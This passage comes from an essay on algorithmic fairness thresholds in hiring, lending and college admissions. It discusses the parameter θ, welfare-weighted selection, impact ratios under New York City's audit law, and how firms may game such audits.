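Investigators also cannot tell from a ratio which decisions to review first. Barach's auditing tool ranks individual decisions by how much a person's protected characteristics, or close proxies for them, changed the score. In an experiment with census data, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people whom those characteristics had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. Barach identifies the harmed people with the same calculation the tool uses, so the experiment shows that the tool can save reviewers time but does not test whether its definition of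 harm is right.

### Advice on θ by sector

Zehlike and colleagues suggest considering two things when choosing θ. The first is how far the scores can be trusted. They recommend a high θ if the training data is probably biased and nobody can check the scores against the truth. This is reasonable, although a designer who knows the source of the bias can usually do better by repairing the data.

The second consideration is the purpose of the decision, which also underlies their proposal for different thresholds in different sectors. They favour a high θ for college admissions and large loans because, like scholarships, these help people to flourish later. A lower θ suits decisions that resemble awards, which recognise past achievements, and they tentatively include job applications in this group.

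This is hard to accept because a job affects someone's income and prospects for years, which is the reason they give for a high θ in college admissions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that long unemployment damages people's finances and health and makes the next interview less likely. In their data, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. The EU's AI Act also lists recruitment systems as high-risk by default.

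Employers look at past performance mainly to predict future work, just as colleges look at grades. An entry-level job is more like a college place than an award, although a promotion based on recorded sales does resemble an award. According to the paper, its discussion of college admissions "easily carries over" to hiring. An employer may have better evidence than a college about the ability that matters, which would justify a lower θ, but that is a reason to trust the scores and belongs under the first consideration.

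Large loans raise a different difficulty, because being selected can hurt people. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, choose selection rates by their effect on welfare. A parameter, α, sets how much extra weight goes to people who are worse off. At α = 0 only the total benefit counts. At α = 1, the value of selecting someone is

log(a + b) − log(b)

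where b is the person's welfare if rejected and a is the gain from being selected. Suppose one applicant has b = 1 and a = 0.8, and another has b = 0.5 and a = 0.6. The first gains more, so α = 0 favours the first. At α = 1 their values are 0.59 and 0.79, which favours the second.

In one scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a mortgage, because they could not repay it and would lose their homes. The best selection rate for that group therefore never exceeds two-thirds, however large α is. If the bank approves 80% of all applicants, parity would mean lending to people whom the loan would harm. In another scenario, some disadvantaged students gain more from university than anybody else. If α is high enough and there are enough places, the best policy admits the whole group, which goes beyond parity. The numbers are invented, but they support a high θ much more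 strongly for college admissions than for large loans.

### The legal minimum, hidden errors and private choices

An adjustable system makes it easy to do the least that the law requires. Raghavan and Kim report that hiring vendors often test a model for group differences, remove the data that contributes to them, and repeat this until the model passes. This may be a sincere attempt at fairness, but it also makes a case harder for a plaintiff to start. A firm can improve its figures without changing the model by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data. It can also use a smaller sample, so the gap is no longer statistically significant.

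The audits posted under New York City's audit law may leave out employers with worse results, because employers have a good deal of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and that 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. These high ratios could also mean that the employers who posted audits had good systems.

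Employers aim just above 0.8 more because the threshold is fixed than because they can adjust their systems. An employer that can't adjust its system can still look for a test that scores 0.81. If a larger disparity always made a practice harder to justify, the employer would benefit from every reduction, even above 0.8. European law is closer to this approach than American law is. Raghavan and Kim add that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later claim, since immunity would give the firm another reason to manipulate the audit. They also see a benefit in parity tests, which push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities.

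Critics can also object that a single impact ratio leaves out too much. It does not measure accuracy, and equal selection rates for large groups can conceal gaps within them. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer selects 30 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 30 Black women. Men and women have equal selection rates, as do Black and white applicants, but the impact ratio for white women compared with white men is 0.67. The pymetrics audit left out such combined groups because the company and the auditors agreed that the EEOC did not treat them as protected.

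An agent can reach the same decision on two profiles that differ only in name but score one lower, so *AgentFairBench* measures differences in scores as well as decisions. If the decision is unchanged, a lower score does no harm when it is used only to apply a pass mark, but it matters if a recruiter later works from the ranking.

A designer should measure more than a single impact ratio, but each additional group makes it more likely that some ratio will look bad by chance, and accuracy, calibration and parity can conflict. It seems better to use the impact ratio to choose among models and the other measures to decide what to investigate. A designer should not deploy a model that is much less accurate for one group just because its impact ratio is good.

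The last objection is political. Citizens disagree about how much accuracy to give up for equality between groups, and a private firm has no special authority to settle the question. A vendor's choice can also affect applicants to many employers. The threshold at pymetrics affected applicants to 156 employers, some of which shared the same model.

Zehlike and colleagues largely agree with this objection. They would like a broad democratic debate about θ, followed by legislation to guide the choice. An impartial party, either a private firm like a financial auditor or a government agency, would then set θ and adjust the scores, and a bank would receive only the adjusted scores. They concede that either kind of party might have conflicts of interest or be influenced by the companies it oversees. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly argues that audits alone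 will not produce accountability, and proposes specific standards with regulatory oversight.

Until legislators act, firms have to choose a level of group fairness themselves. Even a firm that trains its model only for accuracy sets a level, without examining it. Legislators could require firms to compare several models and disclose the results, without setting one ratio for all firms. A ratio set by statute would have more democratic authority than one chosen by a vendor, but firms would soon aim for exactly that number, as some now do with 0.8.
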